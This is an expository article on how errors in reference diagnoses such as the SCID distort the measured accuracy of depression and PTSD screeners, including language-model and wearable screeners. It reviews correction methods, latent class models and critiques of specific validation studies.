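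The manufacturer's study of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 antigen test, overestimated the test's accuracy. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, re-examined the study, which used a PCR test as the reference. The antigen test missed 15.4% of the people whom PCR found to be infected. But PCR misses some infections, often because the swab has picked up no virus, and an antigen test on a swab from the same place will probably miss them too. Assuming that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović calculated that the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infected people.

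The upper figure can be checked by taking 100 infected people. PCR finds 90 of them, and the antigen test finds 84.6% of those 90, or about 76. If the antigen test finds none of the ten that PCR missed, it misses about 24 of the 100. A patient who conceals symptoms is like a swab with no virus on it, because a second test of the same material can't detect what it doesn't contain.

### Differences between groups

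Researchers often check whether a screener works equally well for men and women, or across ages and backgrounds. Label errors can make its accuracy appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. Suppose that 15% of people are depressed in each of two groups, and the screener's true sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both. The interview's sensitivity is 85% in both groups, but its specificity is 98% in the first and 92% in the second, perhaps because the interviewers misread how people in the second group talk about distress. The screener's apparent sensitivity would be 81% in the first group and 62% in the second.

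The same errors can hide a real difference. If the screener's true sensitivity were 70% in the first group and still 90% in the second, it would appear to be 63% and 62%. The comparison can also be unfair when the interviews are equally accurate in both groups, if depression is more common in one of them. With the error rates of the main example, and depression in 20% of women and 10% of men, the apparent sensitivity would be 75% for women and 62% for men.

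Errors are harder to notice when the interview and the screener share them. If both miss depressed people who describe only physical complaints, those people count as true negatives. In a group with many such people, the screener could appear highly accurate while many cases go untreated.

There is some evidence that interview questions work differently across groups. Sunderland and Slade (2024), in *Are there subgroup differences in the accuracy of 'screening' questions*, analysed the opening questions of the CIDI in a survey of 15,893 Australians. Some questions showed differential item functioning, meaning that people with the same underlying level of symptoms tended to answer differently, depending mainly on their age and sex. These results don't establish how much the accuracy of the final diagnoses differs between groups, which researchers would need to know before correcting a comparison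 between them.

### A screener that is better than the interview

Researchers can't discover that a screener is more accurate than the interview by measuring how often the two agree. In the main example, a perfect screener has an apparent sensitivity of 75% and an apparent specificity of 97%. A perfect interview and a screener whose true sensitivity and specificity are 75% and 97% could produce the same four counts, so the researchers couldn't tell from the counts which method had made the mistakes.

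A screener that reproduced every interview label, including the wrong ones, would have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100%. Its true sensitivity would be 85% and its true specificity 95%, the same as the interview's, yet it would rank above a perfect screener. Obradović reports that the US Food and Drug Administration acknowledges in its guidance that a conventional study can never show a new test to be superior to its reference, even if it is.

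Knowing the interview's error rates helps, but may not be enough to determine the screener's true accuracy. In one of Obradović's examples, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, half the people test positive on it, and the new test agrees with 90% of the reference's positive results and 90% of its negative ones. The new test's true sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

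The same difficulty arises whenever people label data for a system that may outperform them. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that treating human labels as the truth assumes that humans are more accurate than the system. They develop a way to estimate how often a system would agree with a perfect judge, using only imperfect human labels. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for contradictions in a system's answers. For example, they found that an AI judge denied a defendant bail but granted it after they added a felony to his record. Researchers could similarly test whether adding a symptom to a transcript changes a depression screener's result from positive to negative. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a screener can be consistent and still be wrong.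 To show that a screener is more accurate than the interview, researchers need independent evidence, such as what later happens to the people the two classify differently.

### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Label errors have different effects depending on whether a developer uses the labels to train a screener or to test it. With the interview from the main example, and errors that depend only on whether a person is depressed, the chance of a positive label is

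5% + 80% × the chance that the person is depressed

Someone who is certainly healthy has a 5% chance of a positive label, and someone who is certainly depressed has an 85% chance. The chance of a positive label rises with the chance of being depressed, so a model that perfectly predicted the first would also rank people correctly by the second. A quarter of the positive labels in its training data would be wrong, but with enough data the errors largely average out, so a screener can become more accurate than the labels it learned from.

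Testing more people doesn't correct for errors in the test labels. The apparent sensitivity in the main example is 70% whether researchers test 20,000 people or two million, and the larger study only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure. According to *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026), most research on label errors has tried to make models robust to them and has paid less attention to whether the reported results are valid.

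*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used datasets. Correcting the errors in two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did not change how the models ranked. That is reassuring for comparisons between models, but a person can spot a wrong image label by looking at the picture again, which isn't possible with a diagnosis that is wrong because the patient hid a symptom.

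Label errors that follow a pattern cause problems in both training and testing. If interviewers regularly record guarded people as healthy, a model trained on those labels will learn to treat a guarded manner as a sign of health, and its errors will count as correct answers on a test set with the same bias.

Even random label errors can make correct probabilities look wrong. If a model correctly gives each person in a group a 99% chance of depression, but only 84% of them are labeled positive, the model will look overconfident. Adjusting it to match the labels would make its probabilities less accurate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this effect and proposes using several labels for each case to estimate the annotators' errors.

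### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know the interview's error rates and can assume that its errors are independent of the screener's, they can calculate the screener's true accuracy. The interview in the main example would diagnose depression in 5% of any group in which nobody was depressed. In other groups, the number of diagnoses above 5% is proportional to the number of depressed people. The screener flagged 4,400 people, and the interview diagnosed 2,380 of them. Five per cent of 4,400 is 220, so the excess is 2,160. Among all 20,000 people, the interview diagnosed 3,400, and subtracting 5% of the total, or 1,000, leaves an excess of 2,400. The flagged group therefore contains 2,160/2,400, or 90%, of the depressed people, which is the screener's true sensitivity.

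In symbols, the corrected sensitivity is

[flagged and diagnosed − (1 − Spᵢ) × flagged] / [diagnosed − (1 − Spᵢ) × everyone]

A similar calculation using the interview's sensitivity gives the screener's specificity. Staquet and colleagues were among the first to publish a correction for label errors. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas that use the counts in a study's results table.

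The calculation is easy, but the result depends heavily on the interview's specificity. The next table applies different assumptions to the same 20,000 results.

| Assumed specificity of the interview | Corrected sensitivity of the screener |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 98% | 76% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 94% | 96% |
| 93% | 104% |

The last figure is impossible, so either the interview's specificity is higher than 93% or the errors are not independent. Researchers rarely know the interview's specificity precisely enough to make this correction. An estimate of 95% from 200 people without depression would have a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, which covers almost the whole range in the table. The screener's corrected specificity changes much less, rising only from 88% to 92% as the interview's assumed sensitivity falls from 100% to 75%.

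AI researchers now use a related correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, when a language model grades other models' answers. People check a sample of the grades to estimate the grader's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose the sample so that the interval is shorter. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader's Youden's index is small, and that reusing error rates for a new model assumes the grader has the same error rates on that model's answers.

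*Post-traumatic stress disorder associated with life-threatening motor vehicle collisions* reports a comparison across four countries in which the CIDI had a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 99% for PTSD, measured against the SCID. Correcting a prevalence estimate for these errors would nearly triple its random error, because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.37 here. Error rates from one study may also not apply to another, since they vary with the patients and with the interviewers' training.

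The error rates also have to come from a comparison with something better than the interview. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* corrected PHQ-9 results from a US national survey with error rates from a large meta-analysis, and allowed for the uncertainty in those rates. Those rates came from comparisons with interviews, so the corrected figure estimates how many people an interview would diagnose and still contains the interview's errors.

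### Latent class models

A latent class model estimates the error rates of several tests without treating any of them as correct. It assumes that each person either has or doesn't have the disorder, though this status is unobserved, and finds the error rates that best explain how often each combination of test results occurs.

Two tests on one group of people don't provide enough information to estimate the prevalence and two error rates for each test, which make five unknowns. The tests have four possible combinations of results, but only three of the proportions are free to vary because all four add up to 100%. With a third test, there are seven free proportions and seven unknowns, so the model can be solved.

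Another method, from Hui and Walter, needs only two tests but requires two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three free proportions, and the six together match the number of unknowns, which are four error rates and two prevalences. Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The researchers who collected the sanatorium data also reported that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture.

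For depression, researchers could give a screener and an interview to people at a family doctor's surgery and at a psychiatric clinic. They would have to assume that each method's error rates are the same in both places and that the two methods' errors are independent. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both skin tests in their own example detect the body's reaction to tuberculin. The culture results agree with Hui and Walter's estimates of missed cases, but they come from the same sanatorium study and can't be used to check the false positives.

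Shared errors can make the estimates badly wrong even when the model fits the data perfectly. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are depressed and that 100 of them hide it completely. An interview, a questionnaire and a chatbot each detect 90% of the other 100, with independent errors, and none of them flags a healthy person. The 100 people who hide their depression test negative on all three, just as healthy people do. The model will therefore estimate that 10% of the group is depressed and that each test detects 90% of cases, when the true figures are 20% and 45%.

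In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived the latent class model's estimates for three tests directly from the observed associations between them. They concluded that the estimates "have no basis" when the tests' errors are dependent, and advised against using the method in practice. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, showed that the usual tests of fit do not reliably detect this dependence.

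Models that allow for shared errors need more information. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), the standard ones require at least four different tests. The Bayesian alternative can use fewer by adding prior beliefs about the error rates, so its results depend partly on those beliefs. Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different patterns of shared error can fit the same data equally well but give different accuracy estimates.

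Other statisticians are less pessimistic. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* found in simulations that ignoring shared errors usually caused little bias when the hidden characteristic had a moderate effect. In psychiatry, *Measuring diagnostic accuracy in the absence of a "gold standard"* recommended using latent class methods cautiously, to supplement evidence such as family history and patients' later outcomes.

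*Clinical and Methodological Factors Related to Reliability of the Best-Estimate Diagnostic Procedure* (1997) shows how hard it is to find independent psychiatric tests. The study analysed three diagnoses for each of 134 people from families with a high rate of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The researchers left out a fourth diagnosis, made by a panel, because two of its members had already made two of the other three. But all the diagnoses relied on the same recorded SCID interview, medical records and family history. In the study's model, most of the disagreement came from missed cases, and specificity was 89% or higher. If a patient had concealed a symptom and nobody else had reported it, every psychiatrist would have lacked the same fact, so the true sensitivity could well be lower than the model's estimate.

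### Interviewing some people again

Repeat interviews provide data about errors, but they can't establish the interview's sensitivity and specificity by themselves. In the main example, 17% of people receive a diagnosis from the interview, and the kappa between the first and second interviews is 0.58. Very different combinations of sensitivity and specificity would produce the same two figures, even if the two interviews' errors were independent.

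| Interview sensitivity | Interview specificity | People actually depressed | Apparent accuracy of a perfect screener (sensitivity / specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 26% | 100% / 89% |
| 85% | 95% | 15% | 75% / 97% |
| 100% | 93% | 11% | 62% / 100% |

To choose between the rows, researchers need a better assessment, such as a LEAD diagnosis, for at least some participants. Statisticians mostly advise against discrepant analysis, which means reassessing only the participants on whom the screener and the interview disagree, where the errors seem to be. Under this method, whose label can change depends partly on the screener's result, and nobody reassesses the people whom both methods got wrong.

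A useless screener that flags 22% of people at random has a true sensitivity of 22%. If a second SCID interview settles every disagreement in the main example, this screener's sensitivity appears to be 37%. For the good screener, the same procedure gives 92%, much closer to the truth than the original 70%. Subtil and colleagues also found that discrepant analysis sometimes works better than the alternatives, but researchers can't tell when it will without already knowing the error rates.

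Reassessing a random sample from all four combinations of results avoids the bias, provided that the analysis weights each person by the number of people they represent. This is expensive because the sample must include many people who are negative on both methods. In the main example, there are 14,580 such people. If researchers reassess only 100 of them and find one who is depressed, that person represents about 146 people, and the estimated sensitivity changes by several points.

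### Reporting a range

Researchers who can't justify a single correction can show how the result changes under different assumptions. Obradović's method calculates the range of true accuracies that fit the data, given the interview's error rates, without assuming anything about shared errors. Researchers can also add the assumption that, when the interview is wrong about someone, the screener is at least as likely to be wrong as right. The method gives these results for the main example.

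| Assumption | Screener's true sensitivity | Screener's true specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The interview is never wrong | 70% | 88% |
| Known error rates, independent errors | 90% | 90% |
| Known error rates, any amount of shared error | 51–94% | 83–91% |
| Known error rates, screener repeats at least half of the interview's errors | 51–73% | 83–87% |

The ranges are wide even though they leave out sampling error and uncertainty about the interview's error rates, both of which Obradović's method can include. The range for specificity is still narrow enough to be useful, so a study may have a clear result for false alarms even if its result for missed cases is vague.

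A critic could object that corrections let developers excuse a weak screener. A company whose product finds 70% of the cases identified by the interview could attribute the missed cases to errors in the interview, choose 94% as the interview's specificity, and advertise a corrected sensitivity of 96%. If the screener repeats half of the interview's errors, its true sensitivity is at most 73%, so the corrected figure is less accurate than the original 70%.

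The objection is a good reason to restrict how developers use corrections. They should choose the error rates before seeing the screener's results, take them from studies they did not run, and publish the uncorrected figures as well. It is a weaker argument for publishing only the uncorrected figures, because those assume that the interview is never wrong, which repeated interviews have disproved. The standard correction also cannot make a useless screener look good, because a screener that flags the same share of people with and without a diagnosis has a Youden's index of zero before and after correction. But the correction can greatly overstate the accuracy of a screener that has some, so trust in a corrected figure should depend on how strong the evidence is that the screener's errors are independent of the interview's.

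## AI screeners tested against interview diagnoses

Zhu and colleagues, whose SCID labels appeared in the section on missing items, used their interviews with 555 adults to test five language models. They asked each model whether the person had depression, PTSD, an anxiety disorder or any current mental disorder.

The transcripts recorded participants speaking for up to three minutes in response to each of five prompts, such as what they had done the day before, a stressful experience and how they had coped with it. The interviewers didn't ask about symptoms, so a transcript would reveal a month of insomnia only if the person mentioned it. Clinicians with master's degrees also gave everyone a SCID. The participants came from several studies of people facing work stress, chronic illness or trauma, and 52% had a current disorder.

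### Accuracy compared with a constant answer

The models' accuracy, the share of people on whom they agreed with the SCID, ranged from 49% to 86%. Giving everyone the same answer would have been about as accurate on three of the four questions.

| Model | Depression | PTSD | Anxiety disorder | Any disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 73% | 62% | 59% |
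| GPT-4o Mini | 77% | 78% | 49% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86% | 81% | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85% | 79% | 68% | 65% |
| Same answer for everyone | 85% ("no") | 77% ("no") | 73% ("no") | 52% ("yes") |

Compared with giving everyone the same answer, the best model was about one percentage point more accurate for depression, four points more accurate for PTSD, and one point less accurate for anxiety. GPT-4.1 Mini was the most accurate model for each of the three specific disorders and the least accurate for "any disorder". A model that rarely predicts a disorder would produce this pattern, because "no" is usually right when 15% of people have the disorder and wrong about half the time when 52% do.

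Accuracy close to that of a constant answer doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing. The team's 2025 paper on the same interviews gives enough detail about GPT-4.1 Mini, which it tested with a slightly different prompt, to work out its results for depression:

| | SCID: present | SCID: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini flags | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini clears | 58 | 457 | 515 |
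| Total | 81 | 474 | 555 |

The model agreed with the SCID on 480 people, only six more than if it had answered "no" for everyone. But 23 of the 40 people it flagged had depression, four times the rate in the whole sample. Its negative answers were much less informative, since 11% of the people it cleared had depression, compared with 15% of the whole sample. Its sensitivity was 28% and its specificity 96%.

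The Matthews correlation coefficient shows this better than accuracy, because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Across all the models and questions, the coefficient ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. A second SCID interview would have had a coefficient of roughly 0.64 for current depression among the patients in the 1992 reliability study and 0.42 among the non-patients. The models therefore agreed with the SCID less well than another SCID interviewer probably would have. All five models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model might do better with the same transcripts.

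### Differences by sex and age

All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini was correct for 91% of men and 82% of women, and LLaMA 3 for 89% and 72%. The models may have misread how women talk about depression, but the gap could also reflect how common depression was in each group. If twice as many women as men had depression, a model that always answered "no" would be correct for 90% of the men and 81% of the women, which is nearly the same gap as GPT-4.1 Mini's.

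Zhu and colleagues don't report how many men and women had each diagnosis, so readers can't choose between these explanations. Sensitivity and specificity for each sex would help, although label errors can distort those too.

The average gap between men and women across the five models was about ten points for both disorders, although Zhu and colleagues describe the sex differences for anxiety as smaller and less consistent. They were less consistent, since GPT-4o Mini did slightly better with women. Zhu and colleagues also report no consistent pattern by age, but for PTSD every model was 14 to 20 points less accurate among people aged 45 to 64 than among those aged 18 to 44. That would follow if PTSD was more common in the older group, because the models that missed most cases would make more errors there.

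### Why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases

Each model wrote a short explanation before giving its answer. To find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed people with a diagnosis, Zhu and colleagues counted how often its explanations used words for symptoms, impaired functioning, and "protective" circumstances such as coping well or having support.

The explanations for missed PTSD cases contained more symptom words on average than those for detected cases (6.3 versus 4.7). The same was true for anxiety (4.2 versus 3.5), where the explanations for missed cases also contained more words about protective factors. For depression, the explanations for missed cases contained fewer words about impairment. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often identified symptoms but gave them too little weight when the person was also coping well.

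That may be right, but the word counts may also include symptoms that the model said were absent. The paper's sample explanation for a "no" answer states that there are no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) or hopelessness. All three terms are on the list of depression symptoms, so this explanation would add three to the count unless the method excluded denials. Zhu and colleagues don't mention that it did.

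Their regression results fit this second reading. For depression, PTSD and anxiety, the model was more likely to answer "no" when there were more symptom words. That would make sense if the model justified a "no" by listing symptoms it hadn't found, whereas it would be strange for it to treat additional PTSD symptoms as evidence against PTSD. The number of symptom words was also almost unrelated to the SCID diagnosis for each of the three disorders.

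The list of protective words has a similar weakness. It includes "therapy" and "counseling", although someone in therapy is probably more likely than average to have a disorder. A clinician could resolve this by reading the explanations for missed cases and marking each symptom as reported or denied. Even then, Zhu and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

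### The 2025 paper's headline figures

Zhu and colleagues' 2025 paper tested a wider range of methods, including classifiers trained on data from some of the participants. Its abstract highlights PTSD, with "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" (recall is another name for sensitivity). The two figures come from different models, so they don't show that a single screener can find nearly everyone with PTSD while making few mistakes.

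| Method | Accuracy for PTSD | Sensitivity for PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, reading short pieces of each transcript | 25% | 98% |
| "Yes" for everyone | 23% | 100% |
| XGBoost classifier | 89% | 29% |
| "No" for everyone in the classifier's test group | 86% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 78% | 64% |

LLaMA 3 reached 98% sensitivity by flagging about 97% of all participants. XGBoost, a standard classification method, reached 89% accuracy using numerical summaries of the transcripts. Its published results are consistent with a test group of 100 people, 14 of whom had PTSD. In that group, it would have found four of the 14 and raised one false alarm, so it would have been right about three more people than if it had answered "no" for everyone.

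RoBERTa, an older language model that the team trained further on these interviews, was probably the best screener of the three. It found nine of the 14 people with PTSD and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 86. Its overall accuracy was well below that of the classifier that missed ten of the 14. With only 14 cases, RoBERTa's sensitivity is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 39% to 84%). The team also tried several settings on the test group, so the best result is probably partly luck.

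The abstract also reports accuracy above 80% for every disorder. For anxiety, this depends on GPT-4.1 Mini's reported accuracy of 86.5%, which can't be correct if its sensitivity was 28.4%, as the paper also reports. Because 27% of participants had an anxiety disorder, missing 71.6% of them would misclassify about 19% of the sample and limit accuracy to 81%. The 86.5% is identical to the model's accuracy for depression, which suggests a copying error. No other method in the paper exceeds 72% accuracy for anxiety.

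### Wrong label, missing evidence or wrong model

When a model's result differs from a person's SCID diagnosis, the diagnosis may be wrong, the transcript may lack the evidence, or the model may have misclassified the evidence in the transcript. Each Kent State participant had one SCID and one transcript, so the design can't identify the cause in any individual case. It does put some limits on SCID error and model error as causes.

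Wrong labels can't explain most of the depression cases that GPT-4.1 Mini missed. If a quarter of the 81 SCID diagnoses were false, as in the main example of the previous section, about 20 people would have been wrongly diagnosed. Even if the model had correctly cleared all 20, 38 of its 58 misses would still be real.

The choice of model and how researchers use it also matter. LLaMA 3's accuracy for depression was 80% in the 2026 paper but only 16% to 30% in the 2025 one, where the team split the transcripts into pieces and averaged the model's answers. The two papers may have used different versions of LLaMA 3, but their interviews and diagnoses were essentially the same and so can't explain the difference.

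The design is least informative about missing evidence. In the published excerpts, one participant mentions having really bad anxiety and starting counselling. Another, a firefighter, describes having coffee with his wife and mowing the lawn, and no reader could tell from that passage whether he had panic disorder.

#### Changing only the transcript

In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the interview transcript on language models' predictions. They recorded two interviews with each of 110 people at a university. The first covered the person's life history, including work, relationships, sleep and health. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about depression, adapted from the MINI. Three language models then read one transcript or the other and predicted the person's answers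 to the ten questions.

GPT-4 Turbo got 97% of the answers right when it read the interview that contained them, and 79% when it read the life history. It found 88% of the reported symptoms from the interview and 40% from the life history. The people, labels and model were the same, so the difference must come from the transcripts. The published figures imply that people reported roughly 15% of the symptoms, so answering "no" to every question would have scored about 85%, higher than the model's 79% from the life histories. The model was better at ranking people, and its symptom totals from the life histories correlated at 0.57 with the totals from the interview.

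A model that reads the diagnostic interview itself has an unfair advantage, which Li and colleagues call criterion contamination. If a student hides her insomnia from the interviewer, both the label and the transcript omit it, and the model's "no" counts as correct. The 97% therefore measures how well the model scores an interview, not how well it detects depression. The advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the participants' PHQ-9 scores. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the PHQ-9 was 0.53 when it read the diagnostic interview and 0.55 when it read the life history.

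#### Asking clinicians to read the same transcript

Another approach is to ask whether experts could have made the diagnosis from the transcript. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, had AI agents interview 101 volunteers in Persian. Two psychologists read each transcript independently, without seeing the AI's conclusions, and then agreed that 43 transcripts supported a diagnosis. The team's diagnostic agent ranked the psychologists' main diagnosis first in 29 of these. Of the other 58, the agent also withheld a diagnosis in 39 but proposed one in 19.

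The psychologists and the agent had the same evidence, so missing information can't explain those 19 disagreements. But the study can't establish whether any volunteers had a disorder. If the AI interviewer never asked about mania, the psychologists and the agent would both miss it. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for independent clinical assessments.

The Kent State team could combine this approach with its SCID diagnoses. Clinicians who didn't know the diagnoses would read the transcripts and judge whether each contained evidence of depression.

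| SCID | Clinicians reading the transcript | Model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Find evidence | No | Model error |
| Present | Find too little evidence | No | Missing evidence or wrong label |
| Absent | Find too little evidence | Yes | Model error |
| Absent | Find evidence | Yes | Wrong label, or distress that doesn't meet the criteria |

Repeating the SCID for people in the second and fourth rows would help to separate the remaining explanations. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* used a similar but more limited check. It compared three models with specialists' symptom ratings for 101 cancer patients in South Korea, and clinicians then reviewed the mismatches to separate ambiguous cases from definite model errors. Reviewing only the mismatches is a good way to learn why a model fails, but using those reviews to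 recalculate its accuracy would introduce the bias of discrepant analysis.

Models could also be allowed to answer that a transcript doesn't contain enough information. The Kent State prompts required a "yes" or "no", so a "no" could mean either that the person seemed well or that the transcript was insufficient to judge. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* also allowed "not assessable". Ten models read transcripts of three simulated interviews and rated 100 symptoms and signs, while 108 early-career clinicians rated the video recordings. Even for items that a transcript can reveal, the models chose "not assessable" more often than the clinicians (19.4% compared with 11.4%), while the clinicians tended to infer symptoms that weren't there.

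When an AI conducts the interview itself, failing to gather evidence is also its error. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a Google model to interview psychiatric patients. When psychiatrists played the patients, other psychiatrists rated the trained model's list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% before training. But in a separate test with simulated patients, the trained model left out at least one critical question in 61% of interviews. Schmidgall and colleagues say the model needs further work before a trial with real patients.

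### Adaptive questionnaires for depression

Developers were comparing computerised screeners with the SCID well before language models. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the person's previous answers and stops when its estimate is precise enough. *Development of a computerized adaptive test for depression* describes the CAT-DI, which has a bank of 389 questions but needed an average of 12 per person. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with scores from the full bank. Compared with SCID diagnoses of major depression, it had 92% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

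A related test, the CAD-MDD, predicts the diagnosis instead of measuring severity. *The Future of Mental Health Diagnostic Screening* (Gibbons, Frank and Kupfer, 2013) reported a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 87% against a clinician's interview of one to two hours. The test asked an average of four questions and usually took less than a minute.

These results are far better than those of the Kent State models, but the tasks were very different, since the adaptive tests used direct questions about depression. The CAT-DI's accuracy figures also come from a sample of depressed patients and healthy controls, which leaves out many of the people who are hardest to classify. Suppose the test clears 88% of healthy people but only 60% (an invented figure) of people who have PTSD or an anxiety disorder without depression. In a clinic where half of the people without depression have one of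 those disorders, its specificity would be 74%. If 20% of the clinic's patients were depressed, the share of flagged patients who had depression would fall from 66% to 47%.

In *CAD-MDD*, a letter to the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, Carroll (2014) objected to Gibbons and colleagues calling their product a "diagnostic screening tool". Carroll considered the phrase self-contradictory, because a screening test estimates how likely a disease is and leaves the diagnosis to another procedure. The developers themselves had written that screening measures like theirs "are not diagnostic measures". The difference matters in practice because, even with their test's accuracy, only 45% of the people it flags would have depression in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed.

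WorldVistA's *205 (205) MH REPORT (601.93)*, a later report template for the test used in veterans' health records, warns clinicians that the result "is not sufficient to use alone for diagnostic purposes".

### A wearable screener for PTSD

Some newer screeners don't use language. Wislocki, Naderi and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder With Rest-Activity Data*, gave male veterans and service members a wrist monitor for a week and asked them to rate their sleep each morning. Trained graduate students interviewed them with the SCID-5. Of the 33 men in the analysis, eight had PTSD. The model classified 88% of the men correctly, while answering "no" for every man would have been right 76% of the time. Its sensitivity was 63% and its specificity 96%.

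The sensitivity of 63% means that the model correctly identified five of the eight men with the diagnosis, and its 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 86%. The result may also be too high. Wislocki and colleagues tested the model on each man after training it on the others, which normally keeps his own diagnosis from influencing the model. But they had already used data from all the men to choose which measurements to include, so each man's diagnosis had still influenced the model they tested on him.

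They also trained the model to predict scores on the PCL-5, a PTSD questionnaire. With a cut-off of 31, which 11 men reached, the AUC was 0.84. With a cut-off of 38, which seven reached, it was 0.47, no better than chance. Changing the labels of four men was therefore enough to eliminate the model's apparent accuracy. The SCID results could be just as sensitive to a few labels, since a second interviewer might well disagree about one or two of the eight diagnoses.

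### Blinding, timing and selection

A study's design can make a screener look better or worse than it is, even when the labels come from a good interview.

| Study | Gap between test and interview | Who had the interview | Case mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Same period, with no number of days given | Everyone | Adults under stress, half with a disorder |
| Li and colleagues | Same session | Everyone | People at a university |
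| Wislocki and colleagues | Same week | Everyone | Male veterans and service members exposed to trauma |

**Blinding.** Interviewers who know a screener's result may lean towards it. That couldn't have happened in these three studies, because the researchers ran their models on data they had already collected. But the evidence the screener uses can also influence interviewers. Li and colleagues' participants described their lives immediately before answering the MINI questions. Hearing someone talk about crying every day could have affected how the interviewer scored an unclear answer, which would have increased the agreement between the label and the life history.

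A long gap between the AI screening and the interview gives people time to recover or become ill, and that change then counts as a screening error. The Kent State papers describe the two assessments as parallel, or within the same time window, which could mean an hour or several weeks.

Older studies often have the same gap in reporting. *The Current State and Validity of Digital Assessment Tools for Psychiatry*, a systematic review, lists a study by Achtyes and colleagues that compared the CAD-MDD with the SCID. The reviewers entered question marks for the timing and the blinding. By contrast, they found that Ballester and colleagues completed their MINI interviews within four weeks and blinded the interviewers to the screening results.

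To save money, researchers may interview everyone a screener flags but only some of the people it clears. This is called partial verification, and it can greatly exaggerate sensitivity. If the Kent State team had given the SCID to all 40 people whom GPT-4.1 Mini flagged for depression and to a random tenth of the 515 it cleared, they would have found 23 cases in the first group and about six in the second. Without a correction for the sampling, sensitivity would appear to be 79% (23 out of 29) instead of 28%, and specificity would appear to be 73% instead of 96%.

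Researchers can correct this by counting each person from the second group ten times, if they chose that group at random. If they interviewed only people who volunteered or seemed unwell, simple weighting will not work. None of the three studies in the table had this problem, which is an important strength of the Kent State data.

A sample can make screening too easy, as the CAT-DI's healthy controls probably did, or unusually hard. Many of the Kent State participants had been through trauma or illness without developing a disorder. A model has to separate their ordinary distress from depression or PTSD, which may be harder than finding depressed people in the general population. But each disorder was also much more common in this group than it would be in a general survey. If 5% of people had depression and GPT-4.1 Mini's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 29% of its flags would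 be correct instead of 58%.

The choice of interview can matter as much as the sample. According to *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA*, the MINI's specificity for depression was 88% in one comparison that used the SCID as the standard and 63% in another that used an unstructured interview by mood disorder specialists.

### Reporting rules and regulators

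STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers most of these points. Researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain why they chose it. They should state how much time passed between the two assessments, whether the people carrying out each one knew the result of the other, and how they handled missing or unclear results. They should also include a table of the actual counts and report margins of error. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension, adds items about the data, the AI system and its fairness to different groups, but it doesn't require any particular interview.

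The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether someone has a condition. It reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with such a standard and recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" for other comparisons. A company that wants to claim its product detects depression, but has compared it only with the PHQ-9, should therefore use the agreement terms.

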